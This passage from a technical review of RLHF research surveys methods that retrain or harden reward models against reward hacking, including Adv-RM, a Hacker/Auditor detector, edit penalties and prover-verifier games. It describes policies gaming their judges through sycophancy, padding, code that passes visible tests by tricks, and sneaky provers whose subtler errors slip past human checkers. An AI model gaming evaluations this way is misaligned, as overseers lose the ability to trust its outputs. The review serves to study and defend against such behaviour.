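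| Where the policy starts | The last round's policy; a blend of old and new weights; the original policy | Restarting from the original policy was most reliable |

After one round, the policy followed the curve that Gao and colleagues found: its gold reward fell sharply and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence, regardless of which labels their judges had trained on. Pooling all labels helped most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200.

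Part of this improvement comes from more data. A judge trained on pooled labels has 4,000 comparisons by round four, up from 1,000 in round one. Gao and colleagues had found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance, so the one-round baseline was weak. The experiment lacks a natural control, a one-round judge trained on 4,000 labels of the original policy's responses.

Two of the other options help to separate the effect of newer labels from that of more labels. One trained the judge on the latest round's labels alone, and the other on an equal sample from all rounds, never with more than 1,000 comparisons. The policies trained with these judges still did far better than the baseline and avoided its collapse. With the number of labels held constant, labels on newer responses helped more. Additional labels improved the result further.

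With the smaller judges, averaging the scores of all the judges so far, or averaging their weights into a single model, did only about as well as using the latest judge alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, taking the mean or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both did nearly as well as pooling the labels. Larger judges did better in every case.

The gains shrank quickly, with most methods improving little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in every configuration after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also found a mismatch between the two sets of scores that averages don't show. They rescaled both sets to the same mean and spread, then used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the shapes of the distributions, including the very high scores that reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward. The mismatch shrank at first as the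 policy moved toward the responses that the judge had trained on, then grew again as the policy moved past them. This happened in all four rounds, and the growth was fastest in the first.

Four rounds of refreshing the reward model delayed the hacking and made it milder, but a gap between its scores and the gold model's remained as the policy moved further away. The experiment doesn't show why. There may have been too few labels, or the reward model, with a hundredth of the gold model's parameters, may have been too small to copy it however many labels it received.

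### Why overoptimized policies stay that way

The worst failure occurred in runs that started each round from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. These policies overoptimized in rounds one and two, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that sampled their labels in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round.

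The continued policies failed to recover even with a better judge because long optimization had lowered their entropy, the spread of different responses they were likely to write. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a policy sometimes produces, so the judge can't reward a good answer that never appears.

Low variety in a policy's answers also makes the labels less informative. Suppose a policy writes padded answers 99.9% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs sent for labeling, about two will contain an answer in any other style. The rest compare two padded answers, so their labels don't show whether padding is good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that a judge's errors can build up and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives.

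The KL penalty did not help here either, because in these runs it measured distance from the policy at the start of the round. If that policy was already bad, the penalty discouraged moving away from it.

Blending is a compromise. The new round starts from

start_new = (1 − η) · start_old + η · trained_old

where start_old is the set of weights at the beginning of the last round, trained_old the set at its end, and η a number between 0 and 1. This pulls the policy part of the way back. On average the blended policies improved from round to round, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover, and the method never caught up with a full restart. Restarting has its own price, since it throws away whatever the policy had correctly learned and limits how far it can go in one round. Wolf and colleagues suspect that blending might win over more rounds, and the larger judges brought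 it closer.

### Judges that are too small, and labels put to better use

Retraining the judge can go wrong even if every label is correct. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) built a simulation in which each response is a point in ten-dimensional space and the true value function has a single narrow peak. The judge was a small neural network that was continually retrained on the policy's 50 most recent samples, each labeled with its exact true value. The policy first moved toward the peak, then drifted away from it. This was especially likely when the judge was too small to represent the true value function, and enlarging the judge substantially improved the outcome.

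Their explanation concerns the policy's influence on its own judge. Whatever the policy writes becomes the next training data, so each response changes the judge's future weights as well as earning a score today. Ordinary training ignores the effect on future weights. Gauthier and colleagues add it back as a correction to the reward, which in its simplified form is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where r is the judge's score, U the true value, and ‖∇r‖ the sensitivity of the score to the judge's weights. The correction lowers the reward wherever the judge overrates a response and raises it wherever the judge underrates one, most strongly where a little retraining would change the score a lot. With it, the simulated policy reached the peak.

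But the formula contains U, so the corrected policy was given the true value of every sample it tried, unlike the ordinary policy. The simulation therefore tests the mechanism but isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Gauthier and colleagues also devised a version without U, which estimates the judge's error from the change in its scores between updates, assuming that a score that has just fallen was too high. They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model, with another model of the same size as the labeler, and used a third model to compare the answers to 817 questions. The version with access to the labeler's true preferences beat standard training 440 to 256. The version without that access won narrowly, 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

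If a small reward model can't be accurate everywhere, developers can also influence where it is accurate without buying more labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model on its old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble what the policy writes now. In that experiment, standard PPO stagnated early, while the policy trained with the reweighted reward model reached a higher final reward. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model trained on earlier responses and keeps adapting it to the current policy's responses during PPO. It reports faster gains in true reward than with a frozen reward model.

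Some of the apparent benefit of fresh labels therefore comes from focusing the judge's training on the right responses. Reweighting can't do this, though, if the starting policy never wrote anything like the current responses, because no old comparisons are then relevant enough to upweight.

### Updating after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment much larger than four rounds of 1,000 labels. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the judges were about as large. The labeler was a reward model built on the far larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It sampled its choice between two responses using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy but unbiased. The team used 200,000 training prompts and measured success as the probability that the labeler would prefer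 the trained policy's answer to the original model's, averaged over 1,000 held-out prompts.

They compared four ways of spending the same labels:

- **Offline.** The original policy writes all the responses. The judge trains once on the labels and stays frozen while the policy trains.
- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches of 64 labels, or 25,600 labels, the judge and the policy both train again from their starting points on all the labels so far. New responses then come from the improved policy. This is the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.
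- **Online.** Judge and policy each take a small step after every batch of 64 labels, and neither ever restarts.
- **Information-directed.** This is the online method with a better choice of questions. The judge has an ensemble of 100 small scoring heads that disagree where it is uncertain. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the labeler compares the pair on which the heads disagree most.

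The last idea saves labels because many comparisons provide almost no information. When asked whether a passage about water intake was positive or negative, the model produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between those teaches the judge nothing about content. The ensemble instead selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral", where the label shows which classification is better.

All three methods that refreshed the judge did much better than offline training. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Offline training did worse because all its labels described the original policy's responses. Overoptimization doesn't explain the gap, since the team saved checkpoints during offline training and kept the one that scored best with the labeler on a separate set of prompts.

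Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million online labels doing the work of a billion offline ones. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method, then extended both curves. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the saving grows as a power of n, and the power depends on the ratio of the two values of b. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that b is a little over twice as large for the information-directed method. Small errors in either b would change the projection enormously, and a billion offline labels is 5,000 times more than anyone in the experiment used. The curve also assumes that both methods approach a perfect win rate in the end. If offline training levels off below that,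 as the logarithmic limit of Aouad and colleagues would suggest, no number of offline labels would catch up and the ratio would lose its meaning. The tenfold saving is a measurement and is impressive enough.

The online policy was never reset, which seems to contradict the finding that continued policies don't recover. But Wolf and colleagues trained their policy for 6,000 steps against a tiny judge between refreshes, while Asghari and colleagues made only a couple of updates against a judge the same size as the policy. If the online policy never went badly wrong, it had nothing to recover from, and the two results are consistent. Nobody has varied the refresh interval and the judge's size separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

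### A collapse that fresh labels did not prevent

Refreshing the reward model after every batch did not by itself keep training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that with earlier online methods, the win rate improves for a while and then falls sharply. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to postpone it, reduced performance. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to the training signal.

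For a prompt X and a pair of responses Y and Y′, the policy's weights θ change in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) ∇ log π(Y|X) − β ∇ KL(π_avg ‖ π)

Here p is the judge's probability that Y beats Y′, ε is the nudge, and π_avg is a running average of the policy's recent weights, which keeps each step small. Each pair appears twice, once in each order. Without the nudge, if p is 0.6, Y receives a signal of +0.1 and Y′ a signal of −0.1. With a nudge of 0.02, the signals become +0.12 and −0.08. If the judge barely separates the two responses, with p at 0.51, the same nudge makes the signals +0.03 and +0.01, so training reinforces both.

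Asghari and colleagues demonstrate the collapse and the fix but don't explain the cause. The most likely cause is an asymmetry between encouraging and discouraging a response. Raising a response's probability trains the policy toward specific text, and learning slows as the probability nears 1. Lowering it only trains the policy away from that text. The log probability can fall without limit, and the probability removed must go to other text, possibly text that nobody has sampled or scored.

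The sampling method fits this account. The team drew each token, a word or piece of a word, from only the five most likely candidates. With this sampling, adding a constant to every signal moves probability toward text that is already likely under the policy and away from the long tail of unlikely tokens, where a language model's output turns to nonsense. If responses had been drawn from the policy's exact probabilities, the constant would have canceled out on average.

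*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) offers some independent support. It studies policies updated many times on responses from an older version of themselves, and finds that training collapses after the policy has pushed low-reward responses far below their original probability. Its remedy is to detect this extreme suppression and mask the updates that would lower those probabilities further. The support is suggestive at best, because the online method of Asghari and colleagues used fresh responses.

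If the account is right, this collapse was mostly not reward hacking. The nudge is the same for every response, so it leaves the judge's ranking unchanged and can't have repaired the judge's errors. It may still have reduced hacking indirectly by keeping the policy closer to ordinary text. A falling true score during online training therefore doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge's errors, and a developer who buys more labels after every such fall may be addressing the wrong problem.

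### Checkable answers as a source of labels

A program can also replace the labeler if the task has answers it can check. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a program to train a reward model and a policy together on mathematics problems with known answers.

Hong and colleagues started from a weakness in answer-checking programs. On a test set of mathematical responses, the program Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But the set contained 549 correct responses, so Math-Verify missed more than a third of them, usually because it couldn't parse an unexpected format, so only its acceptances are reliable. A learned judge can handle unusual formats but can be fooled. They therefore used the judge to score the policy and the program to train the judge.

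The judge is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. Each training step has two parts:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the judge scores them, and the policy updates with GRPO.
2. The judge trains on a pair of responses to the same problem. The better one is a response from the policy that the program accepted. To make the worse one, an assistant model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the program confirms that it no longer passes. If no valid pair turns up, the judge skips the problem.

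The two responses in a pair share most of their wording, but only one is correct, so the judge can't separate them by style and has to rely on correctness. Because the better response always comes from the current policy, the pairs stay up to date as the policy's style changes. The pairs never include the policy's actual exploits labeled as bad.

Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The figures below are the average percent correct across the five benchmarks.

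| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Checking program only | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen judge | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Judge updated every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper gives 38.91 as the frozen judge's average for the Qwen model, but the five scores beside it average 29.17. The drop was therefore about 25 percentage points, larger than the 16% that Hong and colleagues describe.

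With a frozen judge, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached about 58%, then collapsed around step 120 as the judge's average reward jumped to nearly 1. When the judge was updated during training, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. So on this benchmark, updating the judge preserved a gain that the frozen judge had produced temporarily. A developer with a reliable test set could have kept most of that gain by stopping the frozen run early.

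Hong and colleagues also tracked the judge's accuracy on a standard test of answer-checking. The updated judge stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The frozen judge had scored 89.4%, almost the same, yet training against it ruined the policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will behave once a policy starts exploiting its mistakes.

The updated judge beat the checking program by only half a point on each model. This weakens the case for using the method on mathematics, because the program could not be hacked in the same way and did not require training a second model. The method would help more on tasks that no program can check, but those tasks lack its source of reliable lessons, and Hong and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. An assistant model could still spoil a good essay or medical answer, but a person or a stronger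 model would first have to certify that the original was good.

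## Experiments that attack the judge and retrain it

*Cooper* trained its judge on wrong answers that an assistant model generated on request, and never on the policy's own exploits. Other groups search for exploits and retrain the judge on them.

### The attack-and-retrain loop

The loop usually has four steps:

1. An attacker, often a copy of the starting policy, learns to write responses that the judge scores highly but that are bad by some other standard.
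2. A filter keeps the responses that meet both conditions and labels them as bad.
3. The judge trains again on its old data plus the new labels.
4. A new attack begins against the new judge. The loop ends when attacks stop succeeding.

The attacker has to be trained to seek bad responses that the reward model scores highly, because training for a high score alone reaches them slowly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained one policy only for a high score, and continued for three times as long as the training that gave the best results. It wrote a response that the reward model rated above average and the gold model rated very poorly on only about 3% of prompts. The policy they trained to find such responses did so on 93%.

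The methods differ most in how they establish in step 2 that a response is bad. They may use a second reward model, the judge's internal activations, a rule about edits, a known answer or another language model. This choice determines which of the judge's errors the loop can correct.

### A second reward model as the labeler

Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, call their method Adv-RM. The attacker receives

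R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is another reward model, with both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the reference policy's responses to the prompt. C is a penalty large enough that any response below this threshold earns less than any response that clears it. The team tried λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that both models score at 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18, while one that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −2 earns 1 + 20 = 21.

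The filter keeps a response if it clears T(x) and if R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the reference policy's responses. Each response it keeps becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response comes from the reference policy and is one that R₁ scored above average for that prompt. The team added about 1,000 of these pairs, which required no hand labeling, to the human preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

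The attack also worked on three released reward models with 27 billion to 340 billion parameters. Human annotators agreed that the high-scoring response was the worse one in 79% to 100% of the pairs. Most of the weaknesses involved visibly defective text, but they differed between models, and attacks on one model rarely worked on another. Large language models were less reliable than people at confirming the attacks. On the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. A developer who used Llama 405B to supply the labels would have missed most of these exploits.

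To see whether a hardened reward model helps, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on it. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. These runs were short, since ordinary training peaked after about 80 steps. In a second setting with a gold reward, the best policy was only slightly better than before, and the main gain was a later and milder decline. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

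Policy performance was best with around 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell with more, which the team attributes to the attacks being too similar to each other. A third round of attacks and retraining added almost no further gain.

### When disagreement means a bad response

Adv-RM assumes that a response is bad if two reward models disagree strongly about it. The team tested this assumption against a gold reward. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 among ordinary responses from the reference policy and −0.70 among the attacker's responses. So disagreement predicts quality only when it is extreme. On this evidence, ensemble methods that penalize all disagreement during policy training are partly penalizing noise.

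With λ near 10, the attacker's objective is mostly R₂'s score with the sign reversed, so "disagreement" is a loose name for it. Weighting the two models equally cut the success rate from 93% to 16%. Two reward models can disagree because one rates a response good and the other rates it excellent, which doesn't show that the response is bad. The attack works when R₂ gives the response a very low score, so R₂ is acting as a labeler.

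The labeler makes errors too, and some of them may match the target's. In the gold-reward experiment, the two models trained on the same preferences and differed only in the order of the data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any response that every reward model overrates.

The worked example with substance, length and tone shows how this can go wrong. The first judge had weights (1, 0.8, 0.6), and the labelers wrongly put +0.6 on confident tone. Suppose a second judge, trained on the same labels, has weights (1, 0.1, 0.6). It differs on length, which the data covered badly, and has the same error on tone. An attacker that lowers the second judge's score as efficiently as possible, while keeping the first judge's score unchanged, moves in the direction (−0.59, 1, −0.35) and writes longer answers with less substance. These answers have a true value of −0.91, so the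 label that they are bad is correct.

But the attacker also makes its answers less confident, because both judges would have rewarded confidence. The judge is then retrained on bad answers that are long and hesitant. It learns to penalize length more, but it also gets some evidence for its mistaken preference for a confident tone. The loop has found the coverage error but left the shared error unchanged or made it slightly worse.

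### A Hacker and an Auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model frozen and train a separate detector, the Auditor, with 25 to 50 million parameters. The Auditor takes the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which that model computes its score, and outputs A, the estimated probability that a response is genuinely good and not an exploit.

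A language model called the Hacker trains against both. Its reward is

R + 0.5 log A − 0.1 × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

The logarithm is 0 when the Auditor gives a response a probability of 1 of being genuine, and strongly negative when that probability is close to 0. The Hacker therefore gains most from high-scoring exploits that the Auditor fails to detect, and these become the Auditor's next training examples. After a warm-up, the Auditor updates only while the Hacker's exploits are evading detection. A store of older exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them.

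Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, so the team needs a filter here too, and computes S = (1 − C) × G. G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the one people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether, in the reward model's activations, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. For example, if the reward model gives the preferred response 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 3.5, G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, the response looks like more of what people liked, and S is only 0.15. If C is 0.2, the score has risen for some other reason, and S is 1.2.

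A new policy then trains on the reward R × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. The Auditor gave 500 genuine responses an average A of 0.89 and 500 exploits an average of 0.21, while the reward model scored the two groups almost equally (0.91 and 0.89). At γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

The three test domains were sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user objects), length bias, and code gaming (passing the visible tests by tricks instead of solving the problem). The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

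| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| PPO on the frozen reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| PPO on an Adv-RM reward model | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 |
| PPO on a reward model retrained with the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| PPO on the Auditor's gated reward | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

The gated policy scored 78.6 on helpfulness, close to ordinary PPO's 79.2, while retraining the reward model on the same Hacker data lowered the score to 70.4. Gating greatly reduced code gaming but did not eliminate it, and the policy still gamed code almost five times as much as the starting model.

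The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both defenses learned from the same attacker. Beigi and colleagues explain the gap by saying that retraining the reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can learn to get around, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. That explanation is not quite right, since the Auditor is also frozen during policy training, so the policy is again optimizing against a frozen judge, R × A^γ. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from its many exchanges with the Hacker before policy training, and from the activations, which carry information that the single score discards.

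The method needs access to the reward model's internals. The team notes that it also can't correct faults in the preference data, because it uses human-preferred responses as its examples of good work. The team did check those examples against task-specific measures of correctness, which gives the method some protection that Adv-RM lacks.

### Edits that should never raise a score

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid the labeling problem with a rule. Scrambling some letters in a response, or inserting a sentence about something else, should not improve it. If the edited version scores higher than the original, the judge has made a mistake, whether the original was good or bad. The training loss therefore gains a penalty

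w × max(0, R(edited) − R(original))²

where w sets the strength. The penalty is zero whenever the edit lowers the score or leaves it alone. The team applied it to random edits of characters and words, to word swaps chosen with the help of the judge's own gradients, and to inserted sentences. They also used projected gradient descent (PGD), which nudges the numerical representation of the text in a harmful direction and requires the judge to rank the pair correctly anyway. One reward model trained on all four together.

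The test used 100 prompts, each with one good and three bad responses. A search repeatedly edited a bad response until it outscored the good one, for at most 512 steps. The average number of steps counts a failed attack as 512. Inserted-sentence attacks instead succeeded if adding an irrelevant sentence to the good response raised its score.

| Attack on a 3-billion-parameter reward model | Ordinary training: success rate (average steps) | Combined training: success rate (average steps) |
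|---|---|---|
| Random character and word edits | 93% (98) | 63% (276) |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 95% (94) | 65% (272) |
| Natural-sounding word swaps | 99% (49) | 97% (83) |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Combined training almost eliminated the inserted sentences and made the first two attacks about three times as long. The reward model had never trained against the natural-sounding swaps that another language model proposes, and these still succeeded nearly every time.

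How safe a judge appears from attack also depends on how hard the attacker searches. The team showed this with retrievers, models that score documents for a search query. A moderate search of 128 steps succeeded in only 9% of cases against a retriever trained to resist random edits, compared with 72% against an ordinary one. A wider search of 512 steps succeeded against the trained retriever in 78% of cases, so the training had mostly made successful attacks take longer.

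Larger reward models were not reliably more robust either. In one family of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, random edits succeeded against 86%, 57% and 84% of the targets. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand ordinary policy training for longer, but this evidently does not hold for every kind of attack.

### A judge that looks worse and trains better

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B policies on three reward models of the same size: an ordinary one, one with medium-strength adversarial training and one with high-strength adversarial training. They chose the medium strength for each method because it gave the lowest loss on held-out preference data. The high strength used penalties many times larger.

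| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | Held-out loss | Average accuracy on two preference benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.157 | 66.9% |
| Medium strength | 0.154 | 67.8% |
| High strength | 0.158 | 67.1% |

Based on these numbers, a developer would choose the medium model and see no reason to prefer the high-strength model to the ordinary one. But a language model referee preferred the policies from both hardened models to the policy from the ordinary one, with no significant difference between medium and high. Under the weaker KL penalty, the high-strength policy won 46.5% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 42.5%. Under the stronger penalty, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%.

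The differences in held-out loss are tiny, so the safest reading is that the loss failed to predict the benefit, not that it clearly predicted the opposite. The frozen judge in *Cooper* also behaved differently under optimization than on a fixed test set. Policies trained on hardened models drifted less from their starting point, measured by KL divergence per token, and the high-strength model produced the least drift. This is consistent with less hacking, but the experiment has no gold reward to confirm it and relies on a single AI referee.

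### Counting the steps to a fresh exploit

A direct way to tell whether retraining the judge stops hacking or delays it is to train a new attacker against each version and count the steps it needs to win. If the count rises each round but the attacker always finds an exploit, retraining only delays hacking. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this test at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using GPT-4-family models and grade-school math problems with known answers.

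Their main aim was something else. A policy that trains only for correct answers drifts into solutions that people can't follow, and the team wanted solutions that a weaker reader could check. They called the policy the prover and the judge the verifier, and they asked for two properties:

- **Completeness.** The prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

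Soundness is the strict version of "stopped". The team proved that an idealized game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers then respond optimally, has an equilibrium exactly when both properties can hold. Neural networks only approximate this equilibrium, so the experiments measure how close they get.

Each round has two phases. In the first, the verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, drawn from the base prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. In the second, the prover trains with PPO, and a prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover should be right and convincing, the sneaky one wrong and convincing. The reward compares each solution's verifier score with the average for the batch:

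- If the score is above average by v and the solution fits the role, the reward is +v.
- If the score is above average by v and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −v.
- If the score is below average, the reward is −1.

The prover and verifier restart from their original weights in every round, and only the verifier's mix of training examples changes. Wolf and colleagues later got their best results with this combination of pooled data and fresh starts.

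For the test, the team trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. They used three rewards, namely the one above, a stricter version that gives a fixed penalty to any solution that doesn't fit the prover's role, and the verifier's raw score, which ordinary reinforcement learning would use. With the first two rewards, an attack succeeded once 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and the verifier scored them as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the raw score, it succeeded once accuracy fell below 20%. Attackers needed more steps to succeed over five rounds, and the number of steps depended heavily on the verifier's size, measured by the computation used to pretrain it.

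| Verifier's size relative to the prover | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three kinds of attacker still found exploits until the fifth round |
| 1/100 | No attacker found an exploit after the first round, within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds |

When the judge was a thousandth of the prover's size, each round of retraining delayed the exploits longer. When it was a hundredth of the prover's size, retraining stopped them within the 8,000 steps tested. A longer run might still produce exploits, since the hardened retriever did worse when the search grew. Still, this is the best evidence in any of these experiments that a modest number of retraining rounds can keep an easily fooled judge from being fooled within a realistic budget.

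The failure at equal size is odd, since larger verifiers were otherwise harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover as capable as its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

They also ran a version without roles, which is closer to ordinary training with a refreshed judge. The prover maximized the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The next verifier then trained on correct and incorrect solutions sampled from the whole run, including the collapse. The collapse generally came later with each round, and verifiers between 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size benefited most. But when the team attacked these verifiers with the two sneaky rewards, robustness improved only in some cases. Fixing the exploits that an ordinary policy finds did not reliably protect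 the verifier against a policy trained to attack it.

Training the whole system with the stricter sneaky reward did not steadily raise the number of steps to an exploit. The helpful and sneaky provers had settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell right from wrong by recognizing the style. With the original reward, a very small classifier could also identify which prover had written a solution almost perfectly late in the first round, but by the last round it did no better than guessing. Bad examples teach a judge about quality only as long as they look like the good ones. This may be part of why Adv-RM stopped improving after about 1,000 pairs, since a judge can recognize text with glaring defects without understanding what makes an answer good.

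The helpful prover improved from round to round and its solutions stayed readable, but it solved only about 60% of problems, against 80% for a prover trained only for correctness. The team calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The procedure also depends on known answers, so it can make a verifier sound on grade-school arithmetic but can't do the same for a judge of essays.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

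Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, remove most of that loss of accuracy by splitting the prover in two. A solver is trained only to answer correctly and is then frozen. A translator rewrites the solver's work into a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator tries to write convincing proofs of wrong answers. It receives the correct answer so that it knows which answer to avoid without solving the problem.

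They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single prover trained in the older way reached 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the gap. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, consistent with the earlier pattern.

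There were only two rounds, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. But the design removes one objection to this kind of training, because making the verifier harder to fool no longer has to make the answers worse.

### Attacking a rubric before training starts

A rubric is text, so repairing it means rewriting its criteria instead of retraining a model. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of language-model agents to do this before reinforcement learning begins, one prompt at a time.

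An attacker writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion in a rubric despite a serious defect, and it names the defect. A criterion checker confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate quality judge decides whether the defect is real and matters. If so, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are preserved. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

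In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The team measured rubric quality by how often the better of two responses got the higher score, averaged over nine sets of human-labeled or otherwise verified pairs. Rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the prompt reached 70.1%, the best competing method 74.0% and the repaired rubrics 77.1%. The attack needs both to try to exploit the rubric and to write out actual responses, since writing responses without trying to exploit the rubric gave only 72.8%, and looking for exploits without writing them out gave 71.7%. The repaired rubrics also produced the best policies in 13 of 15 downstream comparisons.

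Because the attacks come before training, a developer can inspect the repaired rubric, and the repair has to run only once per prompt. But the attacker can only guess at exploits. It doesn't get the thousands of attempts at each criterion that the policy gets, and it stops after three failures. The same language model also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect that this model can't recognize will go unconfirmed and unrepaired. This is another case of shared error, and the system uses no human labels. Rubric generators that train together with the policy can react to what it does, but they may drift with it.

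### Known exploits and unknown ones

These loops patch only the exploits that a search has found. The usual reply is that exploits resemble one another, so a patch for one should also work against similar ones. Researchers can check this by training a judge to resist one kind of attack and then testing it on another.

Beigi and colleagues found that Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and length bias, but less well between either of these and code gaming. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut response length from 347 tokens to 178, and one trained only on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. The sycophancy Auditor reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. In detection tests, Auditors trained on code and tested on the other two domains, or the reverse, ranked a genuine response above an exploit 55% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Sycophancy and length bias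 are both ways of pleasing a reader, which would explain why a defense against one works on the other.

Tamber and colleagues found the same limits among text edits. Training a reward model on random edits made it more robust to both kinds of word swap but helped much less against inserted sentences, and PGD didn't help against them at all. Surprisingly, training on inserted sentences protected reward models against edits and swaps better than PGD did, though it gave little or no such protection to the retrieval models they also tested.

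Exploits also generalize across domains. Training only on code gaming raised a Hacker's sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, though sycophancy earned it no reward in training. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. An exploit left unpatched in one domain may therefore lead to others elsewhere, and removing one early could prevent several.

The objection is therefore right about distant exploits but too pessimistic about nearby ones. A judge also only has to withstand the attacks a policy finds during its training run. In all three studies that compared them, policies trained on hardened judges did better than those trained on ordinary judges, even though none of the hardened judges had trained on the policy's own exploits. The patches must have covered a good part of the exploits the policies would have found.

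It is hard to tell how much the training attacks covered without testing the judge against a new kind of attacker that gets more steps than the policy will. The 2024 experiment with mathematics came closest to such a test, and even there the raw-score training did not always protect against the other attacks. Training against a detector can also teach a model to hide its errors. Over the rounds of that experiment, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler and hurried human checkers caught fewer of them, though the human figures come from a pilot study with design flaws.

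## Benchmark comparisons of judges and policies trained together

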